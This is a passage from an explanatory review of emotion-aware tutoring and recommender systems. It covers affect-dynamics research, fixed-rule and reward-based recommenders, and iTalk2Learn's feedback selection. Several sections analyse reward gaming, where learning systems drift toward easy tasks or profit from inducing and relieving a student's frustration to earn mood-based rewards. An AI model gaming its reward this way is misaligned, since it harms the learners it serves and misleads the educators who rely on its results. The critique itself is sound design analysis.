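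Boredom scored 0.13 in AutoTutor, 0.26 in the game and 0.21 in Aplusix. It was the most persistent state in all three, although the game result came from only eight students and narrowly missed statistical significance. Frustration scored 0.06, 0.12 and 0.07. For example, if a student is bored 5% of the time, an L of 0.21 means that when she is bored, she has about a 25% chance of still being bored at the next observation, which in Aplusix came three minutes later. That is five times her usual rate, though she is still more likely not to be bored at that point.

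Baker and colleagues also looked at what students did next, particularly whether they "gamed the system" by guessing rapidly or clicking through hints to get answers. Students who do this tend to learn less. In Aplusix, gaming followed boredom more often than chance would predict (L = 0.13). It never followed confusion or frustration, which was surprising because earlier research had linked frustration to gaming. Baker and colleagues treat the link with boredom as holding in both environments, but in the game the overall result was close to zero (L = 0.04), and the support there comes from three students who were bored more than a third of the time. The Aplusix finding is decent evidence that boredom comes before gaming, but the game adds very little.

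Researchers concluded in 2010 that designers should address boredom first and that frustration often needs no treatment. This was a change of direction, because research on responding to users' feelings had concentrated on frustration.

#### Frustration among strong students

Pardos and colleagues (2013) ran affect detectors over the ASSISTments logs of 1,393 students and compared the output with scores on the state maths test. Students who showed more frustration tended to score higher. Boredom and confusion were associated with lower scores when students were solving problems unaided, but with higher scores when the software was guiding them through the steps.

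The frustration result warrants caution because it is the only positive one among the 20 frustration studies that Karumbaiah and colleagues reviewed, and because San Pedro and colleagues later reported a minor computing error in the frustration detector. The corrected detector was about as accurate as the old one, so the error may not have mattered much.

San Pedro and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They applied the corrected detector, along with detectors for boredom and engaged concentration, to five years of ASSISTments logs from 8,454 students. For each problem, they also estimated the probability that the student already knew the skill. Frustration was most common on material students hardly knew and on material they knew very well. Flow theory explains frustration with the unfamiliar material but not with the familiar material. San Pedro and colleagues suggest that able students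 may get annoyed when the software keeps giving them easy problems and they can't ask for harder ones. If so, frustration could be associated with high scores without helping students learn.

Boredom didn't fit flow theory either. Under the theory, it should be most common on easy material, but it was about five percentage points more common on the material students knew least than on the material they knew best. Engaged concentration was about six points less common on the material they knew least. Perhaps these students were bored because they had given up and still had to sit there. If so, a tutor that follows flow theory and gives every bored student harder work would make things worse for many of them.

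The study only partly tests flow theory. The theory concerns how hard a task seems to a student, but San Pedro and colleagues estimated how hard it actually was for that student. They add that ASSISTments is designed to move students on once they master a skill, so boredom from easy work may be unusually rare there. The estimates of students' emotions and knowledge also come from the same logs, which could create some of the correlation. The differences are small, but they do show that a designer can't assume a bored student needs a challenge.

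### Whether feelings follow the predicted path

D'Mello and Graesser's model predicts the sequences in which learners' emotional states occur, so researchers can test it by observing learners. D'Mello and Graesser report that AutoTutor users moved back and forth between engagement and confusion, confusion and frustration, and frustration and boredom, as the model predicted.

Karumbaiah and a partly different group of colleagues later found a mistake in how several studies of this kind had used L, which they describe in *A Re-Analysis and Synthesis of Data on Affect Dynamics in Learning* (2021). Researchers who care about changes of state often delete the repeats, so that "bored, bored, confused" becomes "bored, confused". After that, a student can't be followed by herself in the same state, and every other state becomes likelier. Suppose there are four equally common states and students switch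 between them at random. Each state makes up a quarter of the record, but once repeats are gone, each of the three remaining options has a one-in-three chance of coming next. L is then (1/3 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4), or 0.11. Researchers who tested their results against zero could therefore find a "significant" transition where there was only chance. (The persistence figures from Baker and colleagues don't have this problem, since they count the repeats.)

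After correcting the calculation, the group reanalysed ten datasets, and the results didn't match D'Mello and Graesser's model. This seriously weakens the idea that students typically move from confusion to frustration to boredom, though it doesn't rule out that some do. Confusion often lasts less than a minute, so observers who check each student every three minutes will miss many of the steps. But a tutor that treats confusion as an early warning of boredom is relying on a sequence that the data don't support as a general rule.

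The evidence on how long confusion lasts fits the model better. Lee and colleagues divided the work of students learning to program into 20-second clips. They called confusion "resolved" if at least two unconfused clips followed it, and "prolonged" if it lasted for three clips or more. Resolved confusion was associated with better learning, and prolonged confusion with worse. Liu and colleagues similarly found that brief spells of confusion and frustration, combined in one measure, were associated with larger gains in maths.

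D'Mello and Graesser had people study how a device such as a doorbell works and then diagnose a fault, for instance a bell that gives one short ding and goes silent. Afterwards, the participants watched videos of their own faces and rated, second by second, how confused they had been. In some people confusion rose, peaked, held for a while and then fell. In others it rose slowly and never came down. The people whose confusion fell did better on a later comprehension test.

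Students who resolve their confusion about how a doorbell works would be expected to learn more than those who stay confused, because resolving that confusion is almost the same as learning how the doorbell works. These studies show that prolonged confusion is a bad sign, which is useful to a tutor deciding when to step in, but they can't show that students benefited from being confused in the first place.

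### Experiments that confuse students on purpose

To test whether confusion helps people learn, researchers have to cause it themselves. *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), by D'Mello, Lehman, Pekrun and Graesser, reports two experiments that did so, with 63 and 76 learners. Both experiments used a modified version of Operation ARA, a game about research methods.

Each learner discussed descriptions of scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor called Dr. Williams and a fellow student called Chris. The studies had design flaws, and the learner had to judge them. In the control trials, the characters agreed and were right. In the other trials, they contradicted each other, with one or both saying something false, and then asked the learner whose opinion had more scientific merit. In some cases the learner also got a short text to help them decide. The program corrected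 every falsehood before the conversation ended, and the researchers explained the deception at the end of the experiment.

The researchers measured confusion by asking learners about it and by looking at their answers straight after a contradiction, reasoning that a confused person will answer wrongly or inconsistently. The second measure proved useful because learners were rather reluctant to admit they were confused.

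The contradictions did confuse learners, though not every time. When learners were confused, they scored substantially higher than in the control trials on both multiple-choice tests and transfer tests, some of which asked them to find flaws in studies very unlike the ones they had discussed. Otherwise, they did no better than in the control trials. In a related experiment, the tutor told learners that some of their correct answers were wrong. Those learners then spent longer on an explanatory text. They also learned more than learners who got accurate feedback, but again only if they said the feedback had confused them.

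This is the best evidence that confusion can help, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers could control who saw a contradiction but not who was confused by it. A learner has to be paying attention to notice that Dr. Williams and Chris disagree, and probably has to know something about research methods to be bothered by it. Learners like that might have learned more even without being confused.

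Suppose 40 of 100 learners are attentive and score 70% on the test, while the other 60 score 45%, so the average is 55%. If contradictions confuse all the attentive learners and nobody else, but have no effect on learning, the confused learners will still score 70%. That is 15 points above the control group's average, so confusion will seem to have helped them.

Attention alone doesn't explain the results very neatly. In that example, the learners who weren't confused score 45%, ten points below the control average, but in the real experiments such learners did about as well as in the control trials. However, with 63 and 76 learners, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference.

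The safest comparison is between everyone in the contradiction trials and everyone in the control trials, confused or not, because the researchers controlled that comparison. It is also useful to designers, who can choose to show a contradiction but can't guarantee that it will work. In one such experiment, contradictions on their own didn't raise learning gains. The evidence therefore shows that contradictions can confuse students, the second of the three claims behind steering, and suggests that confused students may benefit. It doesn't yet show that a class will learn more from a tutor that contradicts itself.

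D'Mello and Graesser think confusion helps people learn because it makes them stop, think and look for the error, not because confusion itself teaches. D'Mello and colleagues therefore call confusion productive only if it concerns the material, the learner is trying to resolve it and can do so, and the software helps when needed. D'Mello and Graesser don't recommend deliberately confusing students who are struggling, unmotivated or likely to drop out, a group that includes many of the students for whom schools buy tutoring software.

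### What students do while they are confused

If thinking matters more than feeling, researchers ought to look at what students do when they are confused. Zambrano and colleagues did this in 2026 with 122 middle-school students who played the science mystery game *Crystal Island* for about an hour. Detectors labelled each 20-second clip as confusion, frustration, boredom or engaged concentration, and the researchers recorded what the student was doing in it.

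In every emotional state, students did little except stand or move around in about nine out of ten clips. The main difference was where they were. Bored students were usually wandering outdoors, where the game has no science activities, while confused or frustrated students were mostly inside one of the buildings, perhaps thinking. The fractions student's forty seconds of silence would look similar in a log.

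In the remaining clips, some confused students filled in the game's worksheet, which helps players organise their findings. Those who did this more often tended to have larger learning gains (a rank correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Students who skimmed the reading and conversations while confused also tended to have larger gains (0.25), possibly because they were looking for a particular fact. Students with little confidence in their science ability were more likely to wander outdoors when confused. Students who wandered more when frustrated tended to have smaller gains (−0.26).

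None of these correlations is secure by itself. Zambrano and colleagues ran 175 tests, of which about nine should come out "significant" by chance. They found 19, more than the 4 to 15 their simulation predicted from chance alone. However, none remained significant after the standard correction for running so many tests. Some of the 19 are probably real, but there is no good way yet to tell which.

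The frustration result also seems to conflict with an older study of the same game. Sabourin and Lester found that confused students did better if they kept working on the science, while frustrated students did better if they took a break and explored the island. In the 2026 data, students who explored while frustrated tended to learn less. Both findings could be right, because the two studies measured feelings differently and the older one looked at what students did after they reported a feeling. Designers will have to test whether encouraging frustrated students to explore helps them learn.

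Results like these give designers a reason to watch behaviour as well as feelings. A confused student filling in a worksheet needs different things from one wandering outdoors, even though the detector labels them the same.

### Choosing a target

The evidence for treating a feeling as a problem is strongest for boredom. Boredom has the most negative results, it outlasted the other feelings in all three settings that Baker and colleagues studied, and in one of them it tended to come just before students started gaming the system. Nearly all of this evidence is correlational, however, and a tutor still has to work out why the student is bored. Engaged concentration is a reasonable goal, although it may often result from understanding the lesson.

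A tutoring system can't sensibly decide whether to encourage or eliminate confusion and frustration without some idea of how long they have lasted and whether the student is making progress. For the fractions student, a tutor might point out that 2/5 is smaller than 1/2 and then let her work alone for a while. If her next answer shows that she is still adding the denominators, it should probably explain the mistake. How long to wait is one of the numbers that D'Mello and Graesser did not specify, and for a 13-year-old in a classroom it is still mostly guesswork.

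## How recommenders choose learning content by emotion

Once a tutor has an estimate of the student's emotional state and a target state, it has to choose what to show her next. An affective recommender does this by ranking learning resources, such as problems, worked examples and videos, partly by how the learner feels now or how each resource will probably make her feel. If the fractions student seems frustrated, it might rank a short video about common denominators above another problem.

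Recommenders became popular in entertainment and online shopping before they spread to education. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers from many fields and gives the examples of recommending relaxing music after a stressful day and an upbeat film to someone who needs cheering up. In those cases, the person wants the song or film itself. In education, the recommended item is only a means to learning, as *Learning Outcomes, Assessment, and Evaluation in Educational Recommender Systems* (Askarbekuly and Luković, 2024) points out. A student can enjoy everything a recommender shows her without learning the material.

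### Fixed rules

The simplest affective recommender is a table that assigns a kind of content to each emotion. Shen, Wang and Shen (2009), in *Affective e-Learning*, added such a table to their earlier recommender, which compared what students knew with what they aimed to learn and suggested material to close the gap. The table kept this behaviour for engaged students and changed it for students in three other emotional states.

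| Estimated state | What the student gets | Times he changed it in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The usual content, based on progress and goals | 3 |
| Confusion | Examples or case studies on the current topic | 4 |
| Boredom | Video or music he likes, "to ease the tension" | 1 |
| Hopefulness | Music he likes, "to enhance meditation" | 3 |

Only the confusion rule uses emotion to choose different teaching material. The boredom rule is odd even by the researchers' own account, because they describe boredom as unpleasant but sluggish, so there shouldn't be much tension for music to ease. They also say that jokes, music and video can cheer up a bored or frustrated learner, as a good classroom teacher might. Their survey of students at an online college in Shanghai found that having fun was one of four common goals, and music may suit students who have that goal. But it won't make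 the work easier for a student who is bored because he can't do it.

Shen and colleagues tested the rules on one student from their own lab. He wore sensors during sixteen half-hour study sessions, eight with the emotion rules and eight without, in roughly random order. The researchers counted how often he manually changed what the recommender gave him, reasoning that a satisfied user would leave the recommendations alone. He made 11 changes with the emotion rules and 21 without.

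The emotion rules were meant to reduce the number of changes, which fell from 21 to 11, or by 48%. The paper's abstract reports this as "a performance increase of 91%", which is how much larger 21 is than 11. Even the 48% drop is shaky evidence that the rules helped, because if the two versions were equally good and each change was independent, a gap at least this big would turn up about one time in nine. The student could probably also tell which version was running, since the emotion rules played him music.

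The comparison didn't measure learning, and the number of changes is a particularly bad substitute when the content is music. Someone who is bored with studying has little reason to replace a song he likes. The learner in the comparison made only one change while bored, which you'd expect whether the music revived him or he was glad to stop working.

One advantage of a table like this is that a teacher can read it and object to a row. But it gives the same response to everyone in a given emotional state, regardless of what caused the state or how long it has lasted. It also has no row for frustration, one of eight emotions in the researchers' wider model.

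### Emotion tags on resources

Designers can tag every resource with an emotion and have software compare the tags with the student's emotional state, instead of writing a rule for each state. The tags can come from the resource's words or from the feelings of people who have used it.

To tag a document from its words, the software picks out the keywords, finds the sentences that contain them, and looks up the words in a dictionary that scores them from negative to positive. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to sentences with several keywords. The result describes the tone of the writing, which may have little to do with how it affects the reader. A cheerful page about common denominators can still baffle a student learning fractions. The dictionary could also easily give low scores to neutral maths terms such as "negative", "improper" and "problem".

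The software can tag a resource by averaging its estimates of how students feel while using it. This is closer to what a designer needs to know, but it depends on who those students are. If hardly anyone opens the common-denominator video until they are stuck, many viewers will be frustrated, and the software may tag a helpful video as frustrating. Comparing how students felt before and after watching would be fairer. The affect detector's mistakes also affect the tags, and the software can't tag a new resource this way until somebody has used it. It can start with tags based on words and replace them as the records build up.

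The recommender can then discard everything that isn't about the current topic, which also saves computing time, and rank what remains by emotion, often along with other information such as the student's level.

#### Matching a mood or compensating for it

Even when content is tagged by emotion, the designer must decide which emotion the recommender should look for. A recommender can match the student's mood, giving happy content to a happy student, or compensate for it, responding to an unpleasant emotion with resources that tend to produce pleasant ones.

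Matching content to a person's emotion makes sense for music, since a sad person may well want a sad song. In a lesson on fractions, strict matching would give a frustrated student the page that other people found frustrating, with no obvious benefit. Matching the tone is easier to justify, because constant cheerfulness might irritate a student who is having a bad afternoon. A strict matching system can also return nothing if no resource on the topic has the right tag.

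Compensating is closer to what tutoring researchers mean by steering, but it treats every unpleasant feeling as something to remove. The studies of resolved and prolonged confusion suggest that this is a mistake when a student is about to find her own error. A designer could set the system to compensate for boredom and leave brief confusion alone, though that rule would come from a theory of learning rather than from the tags.

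#### Learning from similar students

Collaborative filtering recommends what similar users rated highly. In an emotion-aware version, two students can count as similar partly because the same resources made them feel the same way. The recommender then uses only the ratings that similar students gave while feeling the emotion the current student feels now.

For example, suppose that five similar students rated each of two resources out of 5 (the ratings are invented).

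| Resource | Ratings while frustrated | Ratings while bored | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video about fraction bars | 5, 5, 4 | 2, 2 | 3.6 |
| Race against the clock | 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 |

An ordinary recommender would treat the video and the race almost the same. One that accounts for emotion would give the video to a frustrated student and the race to a bored one, without needing a theory of which content suits which feeling. But it splits the ratings into smaller groups, so a recommendation may rest on the ratings of two or three people.

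Ratings also measure how much students liked something. Askarbekuly and Luković found that educational recommenders most often optimised user ratings, including indirect ones such as clicks. They cite one study in which greater satisfaction didn't necessarily go with better academic performance.

### Recommendations written by educators

Santos and Boticario (2012), in *Affective Issues in Semantic Educational Recommender Systems*, proposed asking teachers what to recommend, since researchers didn't know how best to respond to a student's feelings. Their method, called TORMES, has four stages:

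1. Interview educators about how they notice students' emotions and what they do about them, and look for patterns in course data.
2. Write a scenario in which a student lacks support, then a second version in which a recommendation solves the problem.
3. Have a group of experienced educators revise the recommendations until they agree.
4. Try them in a course and ask teachers and students to rate them.

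Each finished recommendation names an action, the conditions that trigger it, the wording the student will see, and an educational justification the student can read on request. The action can be something other than content, such as posting a message in the course forum. In Santos and Boticario's example, an educator thinks students who rarely contribute have lost motivation. In the data, most of these students are solitary by temperament and have entered the course no more than 12 times, so the educator uses those facts to set the conditions.

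An emotion-aware recommendation adds the student's emotional state to the trigger and an emotional reason to the justification. The designer can also choose the voice that delivers the message, such as a calm or an angry one. For the fractions student, a teacher might write, "If she is frustrated and has added the denominators twice, suggest the fraction-bar video, because it shows that thirds and halves are different sizes."

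This rule is much more specific than "if bored, play music", because a teacher has tied it to a particular mistake. It also takes far more work to produce. Santos and Boticario admit that the method takes a lot of effort, and they want the reviewing educators to have experience with affective computing, which must rule out most teachers. They expected the effort to become worthwhile as courses reused the recommendations, and hoped that algorithms could eventually write new ones.

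At that point they had tested only the recording equipment, not any emotional recommendations. In a pilot, two people did maths exercises of varying difficulty, some with a time limit, while the researchers recorded their faces, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing, typing and mouse movements. The equipment could capture all this at once.

### Weighing learning against mood

Many of these choices have the same general form. The recommender estimates how much each resource will teach and how much it will improve the student's emotional state, then adds the two:

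score = expected learning + w × expected emotional benefit

The weight, w, sets how much the emotional benefit counts. Suppose the fractions student is frustrated and the recommender has three options. Both quantities are on scales from 0 to 1, and all the numbers are invented.

| Option | Expected learning | Expected emotional benefit | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
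| Hard problem | 0.8 | 0.3 | **0.95** | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| Worked example | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.90 | **1.20** | 2.40 |
| Music clip | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 | **2.70** |

The hard problem and the worked example tie when 0.8 + 0.3w = 0.6 + 0.6w, which gives w = 0.67. The worked example and the clip tie when 0.6 + 0.6w = 0.9w, which gives w = 2. So the hard problem scores highest when w is below 0.67, the worked example when w is between 0.67 and 2, and the clip when w is above 2.

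Better data would improve the estimates in the two middle columns, but w would still be at least partly a value judgement, because data can't determine how much learning a better mood is worth. Whether the designer, the school or the student should make that judgement is an ethical question. Fixed rules contain the same judgement implicitly. On these numbers, a rule that plays music to this student is equivalent to setting w above 2.

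Part of w may be a factual matter, though. If designers care about a student's mood only because it affects what she learns, a complete estimate of her learning would already include that effect, and w should be zero. Real estimates usually cover only the next problem or the next few minutes, so they leave out the learning she'll lose if she gets frustrated and quits. A positive w can roughly correct for that omission. The rest of w is the value the designers place on her feeling better for its own sake.

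### Learning what to recommend

Some recent systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that lead to more reward. One common method, Q-learning, keeps a value Q for each combination of a state and an action. Q estimates the total reward to expect from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards. After each action, the program updates it:

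new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. Suppose "give an easier problem to a frustrated student" has a Q of 0.5. The student solves the problem, which earns a reward of 1, and the best option in her new state has a Q of 0.6. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.54 − 0.5), or about 0.60. The program is now a little more likely to give the next frustrated student an easier problem.

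Designers don't have to write a rule for frustration, but they still have to decide what earns a reward, and that decision again involves the weight w. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes a large tutoring system whose designers wanted students to gain knowledge and stay engaged. Software can't observe either of these directly, so the reward was a weighted sum of two things it could observe, whether the student succeeded when she retried the question and how well she did in the whole session.

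#### Counting the risk that a student leaves

In *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026) built a recommender for language learners that estimates the probability that a learner will continue, and uses it to discount the learning she might do later. The recommender needs no separate reward for engagement.

The three options for the fractions student show how this works. Suppose the rest of the lesson is worth 2 on the learning scale, and she has a 30% chance of quitting after the hard problem, 10% after the worked example and 5% after the music clip. (These numbers are invented too.)

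- Hard problem: 0.8 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.2
- Worked example: 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4
- Music clip: 0 + 0.95 × 2 = 1.9

The recommender chooses the worked example even though her mood has no value of its own in the sum. In tests on 23 million learning records from 33,700 learners, Zhai and colleagues' system did better than competing methods on course completion, final test scores and the amount of material covered. However, it responds to engagement and doesn't have to detect whether a learner is bored or frustrated.

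This approach suits adults who study a language by choice. A 13-year-old in a maths lesson usually can't leave, so a system that counts only the risk of quitting could make her miserable without lowering its score.

#### Trying every weight, or changing it

Designers who do want to give engagement its own value can at least see the consequences before they choose a weight. *Balancing Learning and Engagement in Game-Based Learning Environments with Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Sawyer, Rowe and Lester, 2017) notes that the two aims may support each other or compete. The study used records of students playing a science game to find a set of teaching policies, each of which is best for some balance between the aims. The thresholds of 0.67 and 2 similarly show which of the three options above is best at a given weight. The policies in the set balanced the aims better than policies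 trained on a single aim, but a person still has to choose one.

Yuh and Jain (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, describe a tutor that adjusts the weights in its reward for each learner. Forty people practised landing a simulated drone while the tutor chose whether to help with the controls and what tone its feedback took. It didn't recommend content, but its reward is a rare worked-out example of how to weight several goals. The goals were confidence that matched the learner's performance, a suitable mental workload, and progress in the skill. The weights started equal. After each block of ten attempts, the software measured how far the learner was from each goal and shifted weight towards the goal with the biggest gap.

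The published formula squares the gaps, so gaps of 20 and 10 points become 400 and 100, and is then meant to give practically all the weight to the largest. The main priority changed during training for 16 of the 40 people. Yuh and Jain acknowledge that they can't tell whether these people benefited, since the study wasn't designed to show how the same people would have done without the change. Groups with different priorities had different final scores but didn't differ significantly in how much they had improved, so some groups may have been better from the start.

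Adaptive weights also shift the value judgement to other design choices. Yuh and Jain still had to choose the three goals, set the performance target at 850 points out of 1,000, and decide that the biggest gap should get the most attention.

### Drift towards easy content

A program that learns from rewards learns to do whatever is rewarded, which may not be what its designers intended. If it is rewarded when students are in a good mood, an obvious way to get the reward is to give them work they can already do.

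*Integrating affective computing and deep learning for learning path optimization* (Zhang, Leong and Li, 2026) describes a reinforcement-learning system for vocational students that infers emotions from faces, voices and text. It makes tasks easier when a student seems frustrated, anxious or confused, and harder when she seems focused or confident. The paper's examples of what earns a reward include finishing a task with positive emotions and spending less time learning, both of which are more likely with easy tasks.

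Suppose that students finish easy tasks in a good mood 90% of the time and hard tasks 50% of the time, and that the recommender earns a reward of 1 each time they do, whether or not they learned anything. With γ = 0.9, as in the paper, an endless supply of easy tasks is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9, and an endless supply of hard ones is worth 5. Practice might raise the 50%, but easy tasks would still be worth more until students finished hard ones in a good mood just as often.

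The value of γ casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' argument that such rewards fit long-term goals and avoid short-sighted choices. A reward ten tasks away counts for 35% of its full value, and one 50 tasks away counts for about 0.5%. Even if the designers added a large reward for passing the final exam, it would barely affect the system's recommendations in the first week.

Boredom should limit the drift, because students eventually tire of easy work and their moods get worse. But this protection depends on how well the system detects boredom, and current detectors do so poorly. A system could also respond to boredom by adding entertainment, as Shen and colleagues' rules did. These are predictions from the form of the reward, not effects that Zhang and colleagues observed. Their students scored higher on tests than the control group, so any drift over six weeks can't have been disastrous.

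The details of a reward can create perverse incentives. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) describes a recommender that changes its method after a user has had three or more days of mostly negative or neutral feelings. Part of its reward comes from watching and scrolling, and it gets a fixed bonus whenever the user moves from a negative state to a neutral or positive one. It therefore gets several bonuses from a user whose mood keeps falling and recovering, but none from one who stays cheerful. A tutor with that kind of bonus could, in principle, increase its reward by annoying a student with an impossible problem and then giving her an easy one. Rewarding the student's current state instead of the change would remove that particular incentive.

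One simple defence against drift is to filter by topic, which removes the music clip but not the easy sums. Another is to require a minimum amount of expected learning and use emotion only to choose among the options that meet it. With a minimum of 0.5, the fractions student would get the worked example however heavily the system weighted her mood. Setting the minimum is also a value judgement, but a teacher may find it easier to discuss than w. The most direct defence is to test what students know and include the results in the reward.

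### Whether the recommendations help students learn

Few affective recommenders have been tested for their effect on learning. *Affective recommender systems in the educational field* (2021), a systematic review, found little research on them. Recommenders that ignore emotion haven't been well tested either. Of the 28 educational recommenders that Askarbekuly and Luković reviewed, 12 tried to optimise some measure of learning, and only five of the studies used formal assessment such as coursework or exams. Their review left out conference papers, so it will have missed some tests. According to Hasan and Bunescu, a study by Santos and colleagues showed that adapting content to students' emotions can improve learning.

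The trial by Zhang and colleagues did measure learning. They randomly divided 100 students at a vocational college into two groups of 50 for 18 sessions over six weeks. One group used the emotion-aware system and the other followed a fixed sequence of lessons. The first group scored higher on the final tests in all four subjects: 85 against 78 in maths, 87 against 79 in science, 84 against 75 in language and 83 against 74 in arts. They also finished their tasks in 20.5 hours on average, compared with 28 hours for the other group.

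The paper's figures have several problems. It gives overall averages of 87 and 80, but the four subject scores average about 85 and 77. It reports satisfaction scores of 4.7 and 3.9 out of 5 in one place and 4.6 and 3.8 in another. The control group's 28 hours is more than the 27 hours of scheduled sessions. The control group also has a score for the accuracy of its personalised recommendations, although it followed a fixed path.

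A bigger problem for anyone interested in emotion is that the system also adjusted the work to how well students were doing, which the fixed sequence didn't. Students may have learned more only because the tasks were at the right level. A third group using the same adaptive system with the emotion readings switched off would have shown whether the readings helped. Sudharsan et al. describe a reinforcement-learning tutor meant to balance learning outcomes, engagement and emotional health, and report significant improvements over tutoring that ignores emotion. That comparison is closer to the right one if the two kinds of tutoring were otherwise the same.

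## How tutors choose feedback by predicting the next emotional state

A recommender selects what a student works on next, but a tutor must also choose what to tell her during a problem. The same remark may help one student and annoy another, so some systems predict how the student will feel after each possible message and send the one predicted to produce the best emotional state.

iTalk2Learn, a fractions tutor for children aged 8 to 12, works this way. Grawemeyer, Mavrikis and colleagues, in *Adapting Feedback Types According to Students’ Affective States*, describe the component that makes the choice.

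### How iTalk2Learn picks a message

Children using iTalk2Learn talk aloud as they work. The software uses what a child says and does to estimate whether she is in flow, surprised, confused, frustrated or bored. A remark like "this is tricky" suggests confusion. The software also records whether she followed its last piece of advice.

The tutor then picks a kind of feedback: help with the problem, prompts to reflect, prompts to talk aloud or use mathematical words, advice about moving to the next task, or "affect boosts", which are short encouraging messages. In a separate step, it chooses how to deliver the message. A light bulb can glow until the child clicks it, or a pop-up can block the screen until she closes it.

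To compare the options, the system uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a set of variables linked by tables of probabilities. "Dynamic" means that some of the links run from one moment to the next. For a confused child who ignored the last advice, the tables give the chance that each kind of feedback will improve her state. The general rule can be written as a formula:

chosen feedback = the f that maximises Σ P(s′ | s, f) × v(s′)

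- f is a kind of feedback.
- s is the child's situation now, meaning her estimated state and whether she followed the last advice.
- s′ is a state she might be in after the message.
- P(s′ | s, f) is the probability that she ends up in s′ if the system sends f in situation s.
- v(s′) is how good it is for her to be in s′.
- Σ means that the system adds up P × v over all the possible next states.

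The v is a gloss on the published design, which contains no such symbol. But a system can't look for the biggest improvement unless somebody has ranked the states. The team came closest to publishing a ranking in an earlier study, Grawemeyer, Mavrikis and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of feedback on students’ affective states*. There, a move from confusion to flow counted as an improvement, and so did a move from frustration to confusion. Flow was at the top, and confusion ranked above frustration because of the research suggesting that confusion can help people learn. (Whether designers are entitled to rank children's feelings is an ethical question.)

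Suppose the fractions student is confused. Let flow be worth 1 and frustration 0, and leave the value of confusion open for now. All the numbers here are invented.

| Feedback | Chance of flow | Chance she stays confused | Chance of frustration | Score if confusion is worth 0.5 | Score if confusion is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Exact instruction | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | **0.78** | 0.88 |
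| Hint | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.69 | **0.92** |

For the instruction, the first score is 0.66 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.78. The instruction scores higher than the hint until the value given to confusion reaches about 0.76, and then the hint scores higher. Both columns of scores use the same predictions, so the message she gets depends on how much the designers value confusion.

iTalk2Learn uses a cruder v than this, because its network predicts only whether the child's state will improve. For a confused child, staying confused and becoming frustrated both count as "no improvement". A message with a 70% chance of flow and a 30% chance of frustration would therefore beat all three options in the table, although it is the likeliest to upset her.

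After each message, the system checks how the child seems to feel and updates its probabilities for that child. One simple method is counting. Suppose the 0.66 for instructions carries the weight of 50 earlier cases, 33 of them successes. If instructions fail with this child six times in a row, the estimate drops to 33/56, or 0.59, and the system switches to encouragement, which has an estimate of 0.60. If the earlier cases carried the weight of only ten, two failures would be enough. But a tutor that adapts this fast is easily misled, because each "failure" is inferred by the affect detector and may be wrong.

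### Where the probabilities came from

The team got its training data from Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which people secretly play the part of the software. Twenty-six pupils, aged 9 and 10, each worked for about 20 minutes in an ordinary classroom. The operators could see only the child's screen and followed a script to send prewritten messages, while an assistant listened to the child and told them how she seemed to feel. Researchers then used the recordings to label each child's emotional state before and after each of the 396 messages.

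For confused children, the kind of message made a statistically significant difference.

| Kind of feedback | Example (paraphrased) | Cases in which a confused child moved into flow |
|---|---|---|
| Affect boost | You're working hard, keep going | 68% |
| Instruction | Use the comparison box on your fractions | 67% |
| Task sequence | Well done, click "next" when you're ready | 63% |
| Reflective prompt | What do you notice about these two fractions? | 48% |
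| Talk-aloud prompt | Tell me what you're thinking | 38% |
| Other problem-solving help | Fractions need the same denominator before you add them | 34% |
| Maths vocabulary prompt | Explain that again using "numerator" and "denominator" | 25% |

These percentages don't show how much each message helped. The operators followed a script instead of choosing messages at random, so some kinds of message may have gone to children who were already close to recovering. The comparison also has no cases in which the operators said nothing. Confusion often passes within a minute, so some of the 68% would probably have recovered without any encouragement.

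The data are also uneven. The researchers recorded 181 cases of confusion and 169 of flow, but only 36 of frustration, nine of boredom and three of surprise. Nine cases across seven kinds of feedback are too few for the network to learn much about boredom, the state that designers have most reason to treat as a problem. Grawemeyer and colleagues suggest that children rarely got bored because they were exploring freely and talking. For frustration, affect boosts again did best, with 60% leading to flow, but there were too few cases for a statistical test.

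The labels were uncertain. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.46 in the first set of sessions and 0.56 in the second, both below the 0.6 that a trainee BROMP observer needs to qualify. The researchers resolved the disagreements by discussion, and the agreed labels matched classroom observations better, with a kappa of 0.71.

Grawemeyer and colleagues tested the network by dividing the data into ten parts and predicting each part from the other nine. It was right 82.35% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58, and it correctly predicted 69% of the improvements. These figures imply that roughly 30% of the cases were improvements, so a program that always predicted "no improvement" would have been right about 70% of the time. Some of the correct predictions were probably also easy, since a child already in flow is at the top of the ranking and can't improve.

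Predicting what followed the operators' messages is also easier than choosing messages. To choose well, the network must correctly predict what would have happened if the child had received something else. The data can't show that directly, since she received only one message at a time.

### Why a better mood isn't the same as learning

The fractions student adds denominators, so the most useful feedback would tell her that fractions need a common denominator first. The Wizard-of-Oz study used almost exactly that message as its example of other problem-solving help, which moved confused children into flow 34% of the time. Telling a child to keep going did so 68% of the time. A system that chooses feedback by these rates would encourage the fractions student without telling her that she needs a common denominator.

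Grawemeyer and colleagues suggest that hints and questions kept some children confused because they had to work out what the hint meant, which may explain why the hint did badly. But the children may have needed that effort to learn. The study recorded feelings shortly after each message, so it would have missed any later benefit.

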